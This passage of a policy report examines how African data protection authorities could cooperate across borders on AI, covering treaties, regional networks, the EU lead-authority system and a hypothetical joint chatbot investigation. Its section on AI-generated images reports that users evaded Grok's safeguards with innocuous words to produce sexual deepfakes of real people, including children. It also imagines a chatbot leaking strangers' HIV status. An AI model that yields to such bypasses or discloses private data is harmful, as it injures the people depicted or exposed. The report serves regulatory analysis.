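The next conference, in Zimbabwe, is supposed to check whether members have kept their commitments. That will be hard if the roadmap has no targets, and neither outlet reports any. A commitment by every member to audit one automated lender by 2028, for example, would be easy to check.

### What the treaties require

The African Union (2014) adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. The Malabo Convention needed 15 ratifications to enter into force, received the last of them in May 2023 and took effect that June. The 15 countries were fewer than a third of the Union's 55 member states and did not include Nigeria, Kenya or South Africa. Gabon announced plans to ratify in early 2026, according to Tech Hive Advisory.

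The African Union convention requires each party to have a national DPA whose members take no instructions from any other authority. The state must also give the DPA the people, technology and money it needs. The convention restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, much as the GDPR does. It requires DPAs to set up ways of cooperating with their counterparts abroad, but sets no procedure or deadline. Its more detailed rules on mutual assistance are in the part on cybercrime.

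Niger is a party to the convention, which forbids outside instructions to DPAs. Handing a DPA's duties to the justice and interior ministries is hard to reconcile with that rule. But the convention leaves states to settle disputes by negotiation, and another African government would have little to gain from starting a dispute with Niger over its privacy regulator.

The African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* requires countries in the African Continental Free Trade Area that ratify it to have a data protection law and to let data cross borders for trade. It also affirms each state's right to regulate for public welfare and security, which could conflict with letting data cross borders. If Kenya's DPA stopped a lender from sending loan applications to a scoring model in Rwanda, Rwanda might call that a trade barrier, and Kenya would reply that it was protecting borrowers. The dispute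 would be between the two governments, and the protocol gives DPAs no joint procedure for investigating the lender.

In Abidjan, Kassait also urged African authorities to take part in Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, which is open to countries outside Europe. Senegal, Morocco, Mauritius, Tunisia and Cabo Verde have joined. The treaty requires its parties to help one another. A DPA can ask its counterpart in another member country for facts about a particular use of data there, but the treaty excludes the personal data themselves from what the counterpart hands over. For example, Senegal's DPA could learn from Morocco's how a Moroccan company's chatbot stores conversations, but it would not receive the conversations.

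### Smaller groups and two-country agreements

Member states of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) are considering a bloc of their own. According to Tech Hive Advisory, they held a short session on 12 February 2026 to discuss creating one and drawing up a yearly strategy for taking part in international work. MISA, a media freedom group, had earlier suggested using the region's existing association of communications regulators, because some of them also serve as DPAs. A bloc could help coordinate the region's schemes for supervised testing of new products. *Advancing Regional Regulatory Sandbox Cooperation for Data-Driven Growth in SADC* (Arnold, 2026) describes these schemes as fragmented and mostly about financial technology, with limited involvement by DPAs and little coordination across borders.

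Morocco runs another network with Sahel countries. According to Morocco's DPA, the network began in July 2024 and met again in Marrakech in January 2026, with the authorities of Niger, Mali and Chad among those present (CNDP, 2026). All three also belonged to the continental network. When memberships overlap like this, a small authority can spend much of its travel budget on meetings with the same people.

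French-speaking authorities have the most detailed common text on AI. Their association, AFAPDP, includes members outside Africa and uses the address of France's DPA in Paris. It adopted the *Résolution sur la gouvernance éthique de l'intelligence artificielle* in Mauritius on 25 November 2025. The members called on legislators to ban AI practices that pose an unacceptable risk. They also called for mandatory impact assessments before deployment, records that make a system traceable, and independent audits for bias.

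The most practical part is a shared toolbox, free and in French, that would include model impact assessments for AI, technical guides to anonymising training data, and methods for auditing algorithms. An authority in Togo or Guinea could then ask a bank the right questions without writing its own manual. The toolbox would also cover how poorly training data represent the French-speaking world, which a regulator in London or Nairobi has less reason to study.

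The resolution is weaker on enforcement. Members agreed to share strategies and coordinate joint action through "bilateral" and other recognised mechanisms, subject to confidentiality. The resolution does not create a mechanism between authorities that lack one.

Some pairs of data protection authorities have signed agreements with each other. Zimbabwe's and South Africa's agreement covers joint investigations and includes yearly meetings to set targets, Zhakata reports in *Zim, SA sign data protection agreement*. More than 20,000 people cross their border every day, and remittances exceed $800 million a year, so a money-transfer company's AI could easily harm people in both countries. South Africa also signed a data protection agreement with Eswatini in June 2024, according to the Information Regulator of South Africa's *Information Regulator SA signs MoU with Eswatini Communications Commission*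 (2024).

Nigeria signed agreements with Morocco and The Gambia during the Abidjan week. ITEdgeNews' *NDPC signs MoUs with Morocco and The Gambia* (2026) describes them as strengthening cross-border enforcement. The more modest announcement from CNDP (2026) mentions sharing expertise and good practice, but not joint investigations or orders.

### The statement on AI-generated images

The largest joint action so far concerned fake sexual images. In late December 2025, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, made it easier for people on the social network X to edit other users' pictures. Some users soon found that harmless-looking words such as "paint" or "floss" got past the safeguards, and used Grok to make sexual images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, more than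 23,000 of them showing children. Press estimates were about 1.8 million.

On 23 February 2026, 61 privacy authorities issued the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (EDPS, 2026). A working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, the authorities' worldwide association, coordinated it. Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius and Nigeria signed, but South Africa did not. Without naming Grok, the signatories told developers to build in safeguards, explain what their systems can do, remove harmful images quickly when people ask, and give children extra protection. They also said they aimed to share information about their approaches, which could include enforcement, as far as their laws allowed.

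It is hard to credit the joint statement with much of what happened next, because individual authorities had started earlier. Canada's Privacy Commissioner opened an investigation on 15 January. The Irish authority announced its own inquiry into X six days before the joint statement (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Britain's DPA also opened an investigation that month and said it would work with authorities abroad under its statutory duties to cooperate (ICO, 2026). Neither the British nor the Irish authority appears to have announced a result by early December.

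Canada finished in less than five months. Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) sets out the reasoning, some of which African authorities could reuse:

- The companies argued that users who typed the requests were responsible. The Commissioner replied that X and xAI had built, hosted and offered the tool as a business, and therefore needed valid consent from the people in the pictures.
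- A fake image of an identifiable person is that person's personal information, even though what it depicts never happened.
- Canadian law applied because the companies had a "real and substantial connection" to the country, including millions of users there. They did not need a physical presence.

X and xAI disagreed with the findings but promised quarterly reports and independent audits of their safeguards until they had fully solved the problem. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) explains that the Commissioner had no power to issue orders. Publicity, pressure from other regulators and the size of the Canadian market, where X had 8.8 million daily users, probably helped. An African signatory could ask for copies of these reports, which would cost the companies almost nothing.

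### What the Global Privacy Assembly can do

The Assembly's other main tool is the resolution. In September 2025, along with its resolution on human oversight, it adopted one on using personal data to pre-train, train and fine-tune AI models (fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular use). The members held that ordinary data protection principles, such as having a lawful basis and collecting no more data than necessary, apply at each stage. A small DPA can cite this as the position of most of the world's privacy authorities when a developer claims that anyone is free to train on public posts.

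The developer can reply that the resolution is not law. The Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Rules and Procedures* (2024) describes the Assembly as a forum that has no legal status and exists for dialogue, joint resolutions and the exchange of information.

### How the European lead-authority system works

The European Union went much further with the GDPR's one-stop shop, the rule that led the Rome court to annul Italy's fine on OpenAI. One national DPA, the lead authority, handles a company's cross-border cases on behalf of the others. People can still complain to their own DPA, which takes part as a "concerned" authority.

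The lead authority investigates and sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to object. If the lead rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the disagreement by a two-thirds vote, normally within a month or two, and the lead has to follow the result. The Board used this process to tell Ireland's authority to raise its fine on WhatsApp.

The system lets a company discuss an AI agent with one lead authority instead of 27 regulators, and it can bring quick results when the two are already talking. *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 X stopped training models on information about other people gathered by its AI agent Grok Bot, after the Irish authority asked it to. On 4 December, the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (Data Protection Commission,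 2026) described similar talks with several global technology companies for which Ireland is the lead.

Formal decisions have been much slower. The Austrian group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, and Ireland's data protection authority announced its final decisions in January 2023. Other authorities could object only once the Irish authority had written a draft, and until then they had few ways to speed it up. In an emergency, one of these other authorities can act alone, but its measures last no more than three months.

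A regulation that the EU adopted in November 2025, which applies from April 2027, is meant to speed up the process. It gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases, and requires it to tell the other authorities about the main issues earlier. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, a complex case could take 27 months to reach a draft decision, and several AI models may have been released and replaced by then.

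To copy the system, African countries would first need laws similar enough for one authority to apply on behalf of the rest, a board whose decisions bind national regulators, and courts that accept the result. They would also inherit its main weakness, which is that a developer could choose its regulator by choosing where to put its African headquarters. It might choose a country whose regulator has six employees, or one whose minister can tell the regulator what to do. Kenya is a natural place for a regional office, and its highest single fine is about $38,000.

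### Ten regulators and one chatbot

Suppose an American company's chatbot gives a user in Nairobi the name, phone number and HIV status of a stranger. People in Côte d'Ivoire, Eswatini, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Zimbabwe report similar answers. The ten countries' data protection authorities decide to investigate together.

| Step | Possible under present law? | What a new agreement would add |
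|---|---|---|
| Divide up the questions | Yes | A duty to take part |
| Share their own test results | Yes, with personal details removed | A common test method |
| Share the company's confidential documents | Only if each country's law allows it or the company agrees | A common legal basis and rules on secrecy |
| Share users' conversations | Only under the rules on sending personal data abroad | Common safeguards |
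| Pool experts | Yes, as advisers | Power to inspect in another country |
| Issue matching orders | Yes, each under its own law | One order valid in all ten countries |
| Collect one another's fines | Generally not | Recognition by national courts |

Two of the ten might drop out before the work starts, because South Africa's and Senegal's laws apply to a foreign company only if it uses equipment or other means in the country. Their authorities could argue that an app on a user's phone meets this condition, as European regulators once argued about cookies on people's computers, but a court might disagree.

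Testing is the easiest part to share because anyone can use the chatbot. Kenya's DPA could write a thousand prompts, and the others could run them in Hausa, Wolof, Zulu and Arabic. Ten authorities are far more likely than one to notice if the chatbot leaks more in some languages than in others. If they split the $400,000 annual cost of a team of four specialists equally, each would pay $40,000, slightly more than Kenya's highest single fine. The specialists could advise all ten, but they could not search an office in Lagos unless Nigerian law let them accompany the officers named in the warrant.

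Evidence from the company is harder to share. Suppose Nigeria's DPA orders the company to hand over a list of its training data, and the company marks it as a trade secret. Ghana's DPA may want the list, but Nigeria's could face a lawsuit for passing it on. A general duty to cooperate does not solve this. South Africa's law, for instance, tasks its regulator with joining initiatives on cross-border enforcement, according to Lexology's *Data Protection & Privacy* (2023), but that does not by itself permit the regulator to send a company's secrets abroad. The quickest solution is to ask the company to waive confidentiality, which it might do to avoid answering the same question from several regulators.

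Ten authorities would need 45 separate agreements to cover every pair. At least three pairs have already signed agreements (South Africa with Zimbabwe, South Africa with Eswatini, and Morocco with Nigeria), though only the one between South Africa and Zimbabwe is known to cover joint investigations. A single agreement open to every member of the African network would be much simpler. The network could draft it, but some authorities might need approval from their parliaments or ministers before signing.

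The authorities could issue matching orders without a treaty by agreeing on one text and each issuing it on the same day under its own law. The text might, for example, require the company to block answers containing private people's medical details and report on its progress within 30 days. The common deadline could not be shorter than Kenya's minimum of 21 days, though Nigeria could act sooner and might do so if people there were at serious risk. Each authority would have to prove its case in its own courts. South Africa's regulator lost the school results case for lack of evidence, so it would be wise to repeat the tests itself.

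If a judge suspended Ghana's order, the other nine countries' orders would remain in force. Those may be enough to get the filter repaired in all ten countries, because a company has little reason to keep a faulty filter for one country after repairing it for nine. The company could also withdraw the chatbot from all ten, and would probably compare the cost of the repair with the money it earned there.

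The arrangement works for this chatbot because each of the ten laws covers a leaked diagnosis. An attack on a power grid that involved no personal data would fall outside all ten, so the authorities would have no power to act on it, even jointly.
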